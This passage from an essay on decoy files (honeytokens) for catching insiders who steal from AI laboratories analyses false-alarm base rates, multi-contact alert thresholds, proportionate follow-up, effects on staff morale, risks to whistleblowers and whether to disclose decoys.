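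For decoys, let b be the base rate, d the share of thieves whom the alert rule flags and f the share of honest people whom it flags. Among all staff, a share b × d are flagged thieves and a share (1 − b) × f are flagged honest people. The predictive value is the first group divided by both:

predictive value = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is a thief equal the odds before the alert times d/f, so d/f measures how strong the evidence is. If thieves and honest staff set off a decoy equally often, the ratio is 1 and an alert proves nothing, however rare alerts are.

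In the earlier example, a thief and nine honest people in a laboratory of 2,000 touched a decoy in a year, so an alert had a predictive value of 10 percent. That assumed the thief was certain to touch one. If a well-informed thief had only a 20 percent chance of doing so, the predictive value would be 0.2/(0.2 + 9), or about 2 percent. The absence of an alert would also be weak evidence of innocence, since it would lower a person's chance of being the thief only from one in 2,000 to about one in 2,500.

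Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits a detection system more than anything else. He imagined a small network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. If the system caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70 percent of intrusions would lower that share to 58 percent, but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 instead would lower it to 2 percent. The false-alarm rate has the larger effect because it can vary a thousandfold, while the detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

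He also worried about the person reading the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. This can help a thief, because an analyst who has closed 30 decoy alerts as harmless will probably look less closely at the next one.

More than 20 years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained and that researchers still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate. It called on them to study false alarms as closely as real detections. A team using decoys could do this by recording why each honest person touched one.

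Summary scores can also hide how many innocent people are involved. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of AI models that look for insider threats in invented company records, gave two models the same score of 0.80 on a standard measure of accuracy. One escalated three people for closer examination and the other escalated 41. *OrgForge-IT* calls a model that gets its accuracy by examining every employee "a review system", not a detection system. Buyers of decoy software should ask how many people it would flag in a workforce of their size.

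### A model of repeated contact

A team can try to reduce f by acting only after repeated touches. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this approach using a model designed for systems such as electricity grids. The rule flags anyone who touches decoys K times within a fixed period. The model assumes that each person is either honest or malicious throughout, and that the two types differ only in how often they touch decoys.

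Suppose there are n decoys, and a person first touches each one at an average rate of λ per week, so the first contact with any decoy comes at a rate of nλ. After that, the person touches each of the other n − 1 decoys at rate λ and returns to the first one at a separate rate, λ'. The second contact therefore comes at a rate of (n − 1)λ + λ'. If the rule requires two contacts (K = 2), it flags the person at the second.

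Call the two rates r₁ and r₂. If they differ, the chance that a person has made two contacts by time T is

1 − (r₂e^(−r₁T) − r₁e^(−r₂T)) / (r₂ − r₁)

One of the paper's examples sets λ at 0.1 and λ' at 0.05 for honest staff. With four decoys, r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 0.35, and the rule has a 0.1726 chance of flagging an honest person within two weeks. If one contact were enough to flag someone, that chance would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.55. For a thief with λ at 0.5 and λ' at 2, r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 3.5. The chance of flagging the thief within two weeks is 0.9585, and flagging takes about five and a half days on average.

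Even with these figures, most of the people flagged would be honest when thieves are rare. In a laboratory of 200 people with one thief, the rule would flag about 34 of the 199 honest staff, so the predictive value is under 3 percent. The table also shows the results if honest staff first touch each decoy at a tenth of the rate (λ = 0.01), with λ' unchanged.

| Honest first-contact rate per decoy | Contacts required | Honest people flagged, out of 199 | Predictive value with one thief present | Predictive value with a 5 percent chance of a thief |
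|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 110 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 34 | 2.7% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 15 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.2 | 45% | 4% |

The table uses illustrative rates that nobody has measured in a workplace. Mehrani and colleagues chose the higher rate for honest users as an example, and the lower one is outside the range they tried. The Columbia students touched each of their own decoys roughly 0.015 to 0.05 times a week, which is between the two rates, but people using a shared store may behave differently.

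The last column is more realistic. In the model, exactly one employee is malicious, but most laboratories probably have no thief in most fortnights. If the chance that a laboratory has a thief is 5 percent, the chance that any given employee is the thief falls from one in 200 to one in 4,000. Even with the lower honest rate and two contacts, about 24 of every 25 flagged people would be innocent.

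The ratio d/f is about 5.6 for two contacts at the higher honest rate. The few published tests closest to measuring such a ratio give similar values, about 5 in the eye-tracking study and about 6 for the best measure in the team guessing game. Neither tested a decoy file. A ratio of 5 or 6 isn't enough to identify one thief among 200 people.

A laboratory would also run its decoys for longer than two weeks. If it reset everyone's count every two weeks and the periods were independent, the rule would flag nearly every honest person at least once a year at the higher rate, and about 14 percent, or 28 of the 199, at the lower rate.

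### Who reaches the threshold

The threshold affects people differently because some come across far more decoys than others. When contacts are rare, the chance of making two rises roughly with the square of the contact rate, so someone who touches decoys twice as often is up to four times as likely to be flagged. In Mehrani and colleagues' example, doubling the honest rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance from 0.1726 to 0.4214. In a research laboratory, those who read most widely would be most affected.

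*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) demonstrates the same effect on a much larger scale. Suppose a surveillance system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, and an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But a rule that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Pollanen adds that people under heavier surveillance are flagged far more often, and that adjusting the threshold can't remove the disparity. A laboratory has fewer decoys than that system has attributes, but its rule likewise counts any combination of contacts that reaches the threshold.

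Mehrani and colleagues assume that a person's contacts with different decoys are independent. This is reasonable for isolated mistakes, but a coding assistant that reads a whole folder can touch four decoys within a second and pass any threshold the team is likely to set. The team could treat contacts within a few minutes of each other as one. It could also count only contacts with different decoys, so that repeatedly opening the same file would not trigger an alert. In the example where honest staff touch decoys less often, this would raise the predictive value from 45 to 65 percent but lower the chance of catching the thief from 96 to 86 percent.

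The model's most doubtful assumption is that thieves touch decoys at least as often as honest staff do. Mehrani and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may recognize and avoid decoys, but their results on who is flagged first depend on this assumption. Suppose an informed thief touches new decoys at half the honest rate, 0.05 instead of 0.1, and returns to them as often as honest staff do. The rule then flags the thief with probability 0.06 and an honest person with probability 0.17, so an alert lowers the chance that the person is the thief from 0.5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

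### Requiring more contacts

If the number of decoys and the monitoring period stay the same, requiring a third contact can only reduce the chance of flagging anyone, honest or malicious. But to catch the same share of thieves as before, a team has to add decoys or watch for longer, and both give honest staff more chances to reach the threshold.

Mehrani and colleagues set a target of catching 99 percent of thieves and looked for the design that flagged the fewest honest people. In one example, with an honest rate of 0.3 and a malicious rate of 1, the two-contact rule needed one decoy for six weeks and flagged an honest person with probability 0.1441. The three-contact rule needed two decoys for the same period and flagged an honest person with probability 0.2198. The three-contact result assumed that a thief who had touched a decoy twice was slow to touch it again. If the thief returned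 quickly, the three-contact rule needed only one decoy and flagged no honest people.

That zero came from an assumption that honest staff never touch the same decoy three times. The assumption seems wrong, because the Columbia student touched decoys nine times in a week and the coding assistant read one configuration file in ten sessions.

Flagging people at their first contact with a decoy performed much worse against the same target. With one contact, only total exposure matters, which is the number of decoys multiplied by the length of time. If honest staff touch decoys at a rate of 0.1 and thieves at a rate of 0.5, any one-contact design that catches 99 percent of thieves must flag at least 60 percent of honest staff. The best two-contact design flagged 28 percent, which is still far too many and suggests that a 99 percent target is a mistake when honest people touch decoys this often.

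The paper also adds the damage a thief does before detection to the cost of each false detection, and chooses the number of decoys and the period to minimize the total. When a false detection cost as much as a week of undetected theft, or ten times as much, waiting for two or three contacts was cheaper than acting on the first in all nine combinations of rates. When a week of theft cost ten times as much as a false detection, acting on the first contact was cheapest in six of the nine.

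These comparisons use a group of five employees, one of whom is a thief, so the base rate is 20 percent. In a laboratory of 200 with one thief, each design would put 199 honest people at risk instead of four. That should favour waiting, even when theft is expensive.

### Duplicity games

Mehrani and colleagues assume that each type of person has fixed habits, but people who suspect that decoys are present may change theirs. In *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Huang and Zhu (2021) model the problem as a game between a defender, who knows which servers are decoys, and an insider, who does not. They aim to configure decoys with both malicious and non-malicious staff in mind.

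The game's figures for insiders' motives come from a public database of security incidents. Of these insiders, 62 percent acted unintentionally, 26 percent were adversarial (acting for reasons such as money or a grudge), and 12 percent were selfish (breaking rules for convenience or fun). The game leaves out the unintentional group because incentives often have no effect on them, so its results have little bearing on accidental touches. It treats 68 percent of the remaining insiders as adversarial. That share comes from people involved in recorded incidents and would be tiny among ordinary laboratory staff.

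Each insider decides whether to open a server by weighing the reward against the risk that it is a decoy. In the main example, a selfish insider gains 1 from a real server and loses 0.3 at a decoy, because the security team quarantines and investigates them. A thief gains 0.9 from a real server and loses 1 at a decoy. If p is the insider's estimate of the chance that a server is a decoy, the selfish insider's expected gain from opening it is (1 − p) − 0.3p, which is positive when p is below about 77 percent. The thief's expected gain is 0.9(1 − p) − p, which is positive when p is below about 47 percent.

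The thief is more cautious because they have more to lose if caught, so with these payoffs the selfish insider will open any server that a thief would open. If both believe a server has a 60 percent chance of being a decoy, only the selfish insider opens it. Every alert then identifies someone who breaks rules for convenience.

The defender has three ways to influence these choices. One is to make some real servers show the signs of a decoy. Suppose that 20 percent of servers are decoys and all of them return an odd error message. If the defender makes 27 percent of the real servers return it too, an insider who sees the message will estimate a 48 percent chance that the server is a decoy. The thief then avoids all the servers with the message, while a selfish insider would still open them. These servers make up about 42 percent of the total, and fewer than half of them are decoys.

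The defender can also make logging in slower or quicker. Huang and Zhu find that this affects selfish insiders more than thieves. They suggest that someone who is only curious may give up during a long login, while a thief expecting a large reward carries on. A laboratory could therefore put its decoys behind an extra login step, so that reaching one takes deliberate effort. The last method is to misreport the number of decoys. In their example, this can leave the defender worse off unless the defender also controls how the servers look.

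The best choice of appearances raised the defender's payoff by 35.6 percent, averaged over every mix of insiders and every share of decoys. That average counts a workforce of only thieves as heavily as one with none, so it does not predict what a laboratory would gain. Huang and Zhu's more useful finding is that in some situations the defender did better with fewer decoys, because selfish insiders caused fewer false alarms.

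### What follow-up an alert justifies

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a security team that monitors many users, few of whom are hackers. Acting on every signal wastes effort because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A team using decoys among staff can also vary its response, starting with steps that would not harm an innocent person. The boundaries below are a matter of judgement.

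| Predictive value | Honest people flagged for each thief | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | More than 99 | Find out why honest people touch the decoy, then move or remove it. Open no file on the person. |
| 1–10% | 9 to 99 | Check existing logs to see which program opened the file and what the account did next. |
| 10–50% | 1 to 9 | Preserve the logs, look for independent evidence and, if none settles the matter, ask the person a neutral question about their work. |
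| Over 50% | Fewer than 1 | Begin a formal investigation and limit access to the most sensitive files while it lasts. |

Most alerts in an open laboratory would probably fall into the first two rows. Investigators can often resolve these by checking the logs, and they should do so before talking to the person, because asking about the file would reveal that it was a decoy. An innocent researcher may mention this to colleagues, and a thief would learn to be more careful.

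Each check changes the odds in the same way as the alert did. In the laboratory of 200 with the higher honest rate, the odds that a flagged person is the thief are about 1 to 36. Suppose the logs also show an upload to a private cloud account, which half of thieves but only one in 100 honest staff would make in the same fortnight. The upload multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the predictive value to about 58 percent. This calculation is valid only if the two signs are independent. Opening many unfamiliar files and touching a decoy usually have the same cause, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

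The starting odds matter just as much. If a laboratory already had reason to put the chance that a particular engineer was selling code at 20 percent, the same decoy alert would raise it to about 58 percent. An identical alert from a randomly chosen colleague would justify only a look at the logs. The bait that Rippling says it used gave strong evidence partly because the company already had a suspect.

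Even an alert with a high predictive value does not establish what the person intended. The courts disagreed about part of Ding's intent even though he had taken hundreds of real files, so opening one fake file cannot justify dismissal. An employer would need evidence that the person had taken something or had tried to use what the decoy offered, such as a false login.

### The cost of accusing an innocent person

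The certainty an employer needs before acting depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose suspending a thief saves B and suspending an innocent person costs C. Suspension pays on average when the alert's predictive value exceeds C/(B + C). If a wrongful suspension costs the laboratory $50,000 in lost work and stopping a thief saves $5 million, the break-even point is about 1 percent. A laboratory that values its model weights at far more than $5 million could, by this calculation, justify suspending hundreds of innocent people to stop one thief.

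The calculation leaves out most of what the innocent person loses. Mehrani and colleagues count only investigation work, disruption and lost productivity as the cost of a false detection, and all of these fall on the employer. A wrongly accused engineer may lose a project, a promotion or their reputation in a field where people know one another. They could also lose the right to stay in the country if it depends on the job. Adding these losses to C raises the break-even point, though nobody has a reliable figure for them.

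It also compares suspension only with doing nothing. A laboratory could instead spend an hour checking the logs, or briefly lower the limit on how much data the account can send out. Either could achieve much of the benefit with much less harm. The employer can lift a transfer limit the next day, but it cannot fully withdraw an accusation once a manager has heard it. The same reasoning is a case against acting on a failed polygraph when an employer tests its whole staff.

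A team also has to decide how long an old alert should count. Mehrani and colleagues leave open when to reset a person's record. Even at the lower contact rate, with four decoys that never change, an honest person would make a second contact after about 37 weeks on average. If the team never clears its records, almost everyone who stays for a few years will look suspicious.

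## Effects on trust and morale

What honest staff think of decoys is harder to measure than the hours spent on alerts, and nobody appears to have published a study of how employees react to decoys aimed at them. Research on reactions to decoys is mostly about attackers and security specialists. For instance, *Honeyquest* (2024), which measures how enticing different decoys are, cites studies of cyber attackers' emotional states and of experts' opinions on deception. The Columbia group reported that decoys did not disturb users' normal activity, but people can resent decoys that don't interrupt their work.

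The best available evidence therefore comes from other ways in which employers deceive, test or watch their staff, none of which closely matches hidden decoys.

### Simulated phishing

Many employers test staff with fake phishing emails that try to get them to click a link or give away a password. Like decoys, these emails deceive staff and record who falls for them. But everyone receives them, the person who clicks usually learns of the trick at once, and the employer treats the click as a mistake. After a decoy alert, the employer has to ask whether the person is a thief. Studies of phishing tests probably understate how bad an investigated employee would feel, although most staff would never come across a decoy.

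The most detailed study is *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024). In January 2023, a manufacturing company sent each of its more than 16,000 employees one of three fake emails without announcing the campaign. Of these employees, 4,520 clicked the link and 3,034 reported the email with a button. The researchers invited both groups to answer a questionnaire straight afterwards, and 309 of those who had clicked and 99 of those who had reported answered it.

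On a scale from 1 to 10, those who clicked rated their stress at that moment at 5.40, against 3.39 for those who reported the email. Clicking probably did less harm than this gap suggests, because those who clicked were no more stressed than on an average working day, which they rated at 5.50, while those who reported the email were well below their own average of 4.81. When asked to compare their stress directly with the minutes before, those who clicked felt slightly more stressed and those who reported the email slightly less. Some of the difference between the groups may be relief at having passed the test.

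Most of those who answered approved of the campaign. Of the 268 people who left usable written comments, 224 considered it effective, including 82 percent of those who had clicked. All 21 employees the researchers interviewed viewed it positively. A few people reacted badly. One who had clicked wrote of feeling "worthless within the company", and another thought that uninterested colleagues might feel "harassed, patronized or perhaps even deceived".

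The approval may be inflated, because only 5.4 percent of those who clicked or reported answered the questionnaire. Schöps and colleagues suspect that some people ignored it because they thought it was part of the test. An employee who had stopped trusting the company would have had even less reason to answer. The questionnaire also did not measure trust, which other researchers had suggested such campaigns might damage.

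Other evidence is similarly mixed. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 21 of a small company's 93 employees answered a survey after two phishing exercises and rated the exercises the most effective of the company's awareness measures. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) cites research that links badly run exercises to annoyance, fatigue and mistrust. *Phishing in the Wild* has the most relevant setting, a national laboratory where 153 employees did not know that a fake email was coming, but it examined why people fell for the email, not what they thought of their employer afterwards.

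Three of the interviewees at the manufacturing company liked having a safe place to practise without repercussions, but that safety is easily lost. The organization in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) also had no penalty for clicking on simulated phishing emails, and staff who clicked tended to do so again unless the training page that followed was carefully designed. The security team there wanted tougher treatment of people who kept clicking. A team that runs decoys could face the same pressure to punish staff who keep opening them, and in an open laboratory those may be the people who read most widely.

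Tests can also create work for people who have nothing to do with them. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a company with more than 30,000 employees that abandoned its first phishing campaign during a trial because reports and questions from staff overwhelmed the service desk. Choosing a supplier for the next campaign took 1,794.5 hours of staff time, worth about €54,000, partly because the company insisted on a way to sort the incoming reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company cancelled another email, which imitated the chief executive, because it caused confusion.

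Decoys in a shared data store would raise questions a few at a time, and researchers would ask colleagues before they asked a help desk. The burden would fall mostly on the researchers who work with data near the decoys, and the security team might never hear about it.

### MITRE's fake recruiter

A 2020 MITRE experiment is closer to a decoy because its bait imitated a spy's approach rather than a fraudster's. *Economic Espionage* describes how MITRE's behavioural psychologists, posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. They modelled the three messages on real approaches by foreign adversaries, and each made the recruiter's purpose clearer than the last.

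The team then asked both employees who had reported the messages and those who had not to attend a one-hour security interview, which included open questions and a 109-item questionnaire about their attitudes, emotions and decisions. At most 39 percent of employees had reported the messages. MITRE used the answers to examine the usual explanations for low reporting, such as doubts about anonymity, fear of retaliation and uncertainty about what the security team would do with a report.

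MITRE's public account does not describe how the team explained the deception to these employees or how the employees reacted. This matters for decoys because an alert may also lead to an unexpected security interview. MITRE may have relevant data, since the questionnaire covered emotions, but its published findings are about reporting.

The reporting rate can help estimate how many detections a loss of trust could prevent. If people noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 percent of cases, as in the Defense Department figures that RAND cited, and reported 39 percent of those signs, colleagues would alert the security team to about 16 percent of thieves. If resentment of decoys cut reporting by a quarter, that share would fall to about 12 percent, and the decoys would have to catch at least four more thieves in every hundred to make up for it. The 40 and 39 percent figures come from different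 settings, and people may be more reluctant to report a friend than a stranger on LinkedIn. Still, if decoys rarely catch informed insiders, even a modest fall in reporting could cancel their benefit.

### Polygraph screening at weapons laboratories

The US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories are more like an AI laboratory than a manufacturing company is, because they employ scientists with rare skills and hold secrets that foreign governments want. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that critics had long accused the department of lax counterintelligence at the laboratories. The department screened staff with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Unlike with a hidden decoy, employees know they are being tested and have to sit through the test.

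The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if a department tested 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, using a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

| Examiners' aim | Spies who fail, out of 10 | Loyal employees who fail, out of 9,990 | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect about 80 percent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
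| Greatly reduce false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

In the first row, a spy is five times as likely to fail the test as a loyal employee, about the same strength of evidence as in the eye-tracking study and the team guessing game. In the second row, the ratio rises to about 51, but the test misses eight of the ten spies. The Council considered both outcomes unacceptable for screening staff at the laboratories.

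The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening might lower morale and productivity at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and might deter people with scarce skills from joining or staying. Some might leave because a false result had cast suspicion on them, and others because they feared one. The Council did not measure these effects. Many of the department's scientists were sceptical of the polygraph at the time, but the department still proposed to keep the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

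An AI laboratory has similar reasons to worry about recruitment, and its researchers can probably find another employer more easily than a weapons designer can. But decoy alerts are easier to check than polygraph results. The Council pointed out that medicine sometimes uses imperfect tests to screen for rare conditions when a more accurate test is available for anyone who fails the first. The polygraph has no such follow-up, but after a decoy alert an analyst can often clear a person by checking the logs, and that person need never hear about it.

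### How suspicion could change research work

Decoys can affect morale only once staff learn about them. They would find out when someone recognized a fake or an investigator asked a clumsy question, and the news would spread. Four of the 21 employees in the phishing interviews had heard of the campaign from colleagues before it reached them, and most had talked about it.

Decoys are likely to make some researchers feel suspected. A researcher who discovers that a file was bait may conclude that their employer sees them as a possible thief, even if the security team placed it at random. This could weaken the sense of support that positive deterrence relies on. The feeling is likely to be strongest in people who touched a decoy while doing their jobs well, for example by trying to find the owner of an abandoned checkpoint.

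Researchers may also read less widely, opening only files they recognize, once they know that a harmless-looking file can lead to an interview. This caution would not hinder a thief who already knows which files to take. If each person in a laboratory of 2,000 spent an extra ten minutes a week checking whether files are safe to open, or redoing work they could have found, the total would be 333 hours a week, about the working time of eight full-time researchers. In the earlier example, honest staff touch decoys nine times a year, and investigating those cases might take only a few days in total.

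Brunken and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Herley, who argued that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses, the value of their time would be about a hundred times what phishing cost. Brunken and colleagues note that the threat has changed since then. The ten-minute figure above is also only an assumption, but if it is roughly right, small changes in how people search would cost far more than the investigations, so a laboratory should try to measure them.

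Decoys could reduce sharing too. Brunken and colleagues also describe research by Kirlappos and others, based on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 people in two organizations. The research found that staff who broke security policies mostly did so because the policies conflicted with their work, and that they often devised their own security measures instead. In a laboratory, a team that disliked decoys in the shared store might move its documents to a private channel, where colleagues could not find them and the security team could not monitor them.

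Decoys could also discourage sharing among researchers who don't feel suspected. A researcher who has spent two days comparing a new model with a fake checkpoint will be less willing to rely on the next checkpoint shared by someone they don't know. Phishing tests don't do this damage, because researchers don't base experiments on emails. A team could limit the damage by never placing fake results where researchers look for real ones.

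Finally, staff may come to distrust the security team. *Phishing Your Staff*, from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), raises this concern about phishing tests. It warns that secret tests make people feel under surveillance and turn the security team into "the enemy", although staff need to be able to ask that team for help. An engineer who accidentally uploads a file to the wrong place and expects to be accused may stay quiet instead of telling the security team within minutes, and the laboratory may lose its best chance to contain the accident.

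### Less intrusive than reading messages

Supporters of decoys can answer that a laboratory has to watch for theft somehow, and that decoys are the mildest way to do it. Tracebit's *Detection scenarios*, published by a company that sells decoys, describes behavioural monitoring as broad and decoys as narrow. Decoys collect nothing about the great majority of staff, who never access one.

Research on workplace monitoring partly supports this view. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined the results of many studies and found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored less invasively, and also where they monitored more openly. Hidden decoys are not very invasive, but they are not open either, so the finding does not settle how staff would react to them. It does suggest that a hidden decoy in a folder is easier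 to defend than hidden software that reads chat messages.

In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional attachment to the employer among those who were closely monitored. Close monitoring meant cameras and the recording of data entry, chats and phone calls. The study was exploratory, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to notice the monitoring. These methods are much more like the software MITRE used to collect indicators from employees' computers than like a decoy.

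Monitoring may also affect recruitment. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, in which job candidates viewed companies with heavy monitoring as less ethical and might be less likely to accept an offer. Giving the usual justifications did not improve this view. If explaining heavy monitoring doesn't help, a laboratory has a reason to choose a lighter method.

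The monitoring studies apply only loosely to decoys, because many of them concern employers who measure how well people work. Researchers at an AI laboratory may accept protections against theft more readily than monitoring of their productivity, particularly if they believe that foreign governments want the models.

The argument that decoys intrude less also assumes that a laboratory uses them instead of broader monitoring. A laboratory that already records file use, messages and uploads only increases its monitoring by adding decoys. One that relies on decoys alone lacks the other logs an analyst would need to establish that an alert was innocent, so the only way to find out may be to question the person. A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary access logs, which record who opened what, and to let analysts look through one person's activity only after an alert, so that the laboratory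 doesn't need to read everyone's messages.

### Employees who collect evidence of wrongdoing

Decoys can put honest whistleblowers at greater risk than anyone else. Suppose an engineer suspects the laboratory of hiding a failed safety test from a regulator. To find out, the engineer might search another team's folders, copy several documents and send them outside the company. This would look much like theft in the logs, and a decoy called "Incident report, do not circulate" would attract the engineer more than it would a thief. The alert could identify the engineer to the employer before the regulator had received anything.

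Regulators depend on whistleblowers. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes how a software engineer at Microsoft told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board in 2024 that its image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. It also reports that restrictive non-disclosure agreements and the threat of losing equity already discourage staff at AI companies from speaking. Individually marked copies are a particular danger to them, because a document that a regulator publishes or shows to the company could reveal whose copy it was.

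The dispute over whether Rippling's payroll manager was a spy or a whistleblower shows that an employer cannot take every claim of whistleblowing at face value. An investigator who finds a decoy alert followed by an upload has to consider where the files went and why.

California has the most specific law in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to qualify as of 26 January 2026.

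California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report critical risks or safety incidents. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that employers must tell these employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) agrees with the premise that staff need a secure channel, but thinks the law falls short overall. A panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that employees must instead meet a high standard to qualify for protection.

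Decoys could weaken this protection. Once a covered employee has shown that a violation of the Act is more likely than not, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its action. A decoy alert could provide such a reason, because the company could say that it dismissed the engineer for opening a restricted file and not for contacting the regulator. This argument would be stronger if the decoy was in a folder that the engineer had no permission to enter, and weaker if it was in a store that everybody reads.

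Legal protection for AI whistleblowers may widen. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or a violation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic's early, private draft of a federal safety bill would also require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James has opened a confidential portal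 for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies.

A laboratory that uses decoys can reduce the risk to whistleblowers without waiting for new laws. It can avoid decoys whose names suggest misconduct, safety failures or dealings with regulators, since a thief looking for model weights has little interest in them. It can also have someone outside the management chain, such as the lawyer who handles anonymous reports, review an alert before the security team names the person to a manager. That reviewer may know about a safety complaint that should be kept from the security analyst. If the employee was gathering evidence for a regulator, the reviewer can stop the alert from reaching the managers whom the complaint concerns.

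## Whether to tell staff that decoys are in use

Hidden decoys are unlikely to stay secret, so a laboratory has to decide whether to tell staff about them before rumours spread, and how much to say.

### Degrees of disclosure

There are several positions between complete secrecy and a published list.

| What the laboratory discloses | What an honest researcher can do with it | What a thief learns |
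|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a general notice that it monitors its systems | Nothing | Nothing |
| That decoys exist | Ask about an unfamiliar file before using it | To distrust anything unfamiliar |
| Which kinds exist, such as false passwords | Take care with those kinds | Which kinds of item are probably safe to take |
| Exact locations, to a few people | Keep maintenance work from setting off alerts | Everything, if the thief is one of the few |

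A laboratory can combine the last row with any of the others, and in practice it has to, since somebody must place the decoys.

Telling staff which kinds of decoys are in use can help a thief identify them. *WiP* reports that researchers found common features in the decoys from one widely used service. The service's false cloud keys all contained the same string of characters, and its decoy documents all had the same file size and internal identifier. A thief who knew the supplier could search for those features before opening anything, so a laboratory that names the kinds of decoys should still keep the supplier's name secret.

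### The case for hiding

If staff don't know that decoys are in use, a thief has no reason to check whether a file is fake, so a decoy can catch one who is careless or hurried. Once staff know, a thief can try to avoid decoys by taking only files that colleagues have mentioned or used. The thief may also switch to a method that no decoy would record, such as photographing a screen.

But decoys are hard to keep secret. In the earlier example, nine honest people touch a decoy each year. If analysts question even two of them, a few more people will learn about the decoys every year, and the well-connected staff who hear first are also the most likely to recognize a fake. Eventually the laboratory could have the disadvantages of both approaches, with thieves who know about the decoys and an honest majority who feel tricked.

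### The case for announcing

The main argument for telling staff about decoys is deterrence, since a person who decides not to steal does no damage. An announcement also loses few detections among engineers who know exactly which files to take, because they would rarely touch a decoy anyway. A stranger using a stolen password may never have seen the announcement. The people it makes harder to catch are mostly staff who have seen it but don't know exactly which files to take, such as a colleague from another team who is collecting models.

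Telling staff about decoys is also fairer. An announcement does not amount to consent, because an employee who dislikes decoys can only put up with them or leave, but staff at least know the rules and can object to them. In a review of workplace monitoring, Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly.

Telling staff that decoys are in use might also lead honest staff to touch fewer of them. Suppose a thief has a 20 percent chance of touching a decoy in a year, and honest staff touch decoys nine times. If a notice cuts those figures to 15 percent and 4.5, the chance that an alert points to the thief rises from 2.2 to 3.2 percent. That is still low, but the team has half as many innocent people to check. Honest touches could instead rise for a while if people go looking for the decoys, as some researchers surely would.

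### The Ben-Gurion experiments

The closest experimental evidence on telling insiders that decoys are in use comes from a Ben-Gurion University study, *Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens* (Shabtai, Bercovitch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers first built software to generate fake records automatically and tested it with invented profiles of people, with details such as age, country, eye colour, job title and education. Users had difficulty distinguishing the fake profiles from real ones.

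One reason to tell staff that decoys are in use is that knowing fakes exist doesn't help a thief who cannot pick them out. This reason may be weaker in a research organization, because a checkpoint from a colleague's project is much harder to fake than a profile of a stranger.

In the second experiment, students played bank employees who had to approve loan requests. A player earned a 10 percent commission for approving a loan properly, or 20 percent for breaking the rules and referring the customer to a private source of funding. Some of the requests were honeytokens, and referring one exposed the player. The researchers told half the players that the data contained fake loans. The other half knew only that the bank could detect improper approvals, not how.

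Players who knew about the decoys broke the rules about as often as those who did not, which Shabtai and colleagues call unexpected. According to a later summary by Sahin, Hebert and Santana de Oliveira in *Lessons Learned from SunDEW*, Shabtai's team suggested two reasons: the decoys may have been too realistic to avoid, and players who got caught lost only a bonus.

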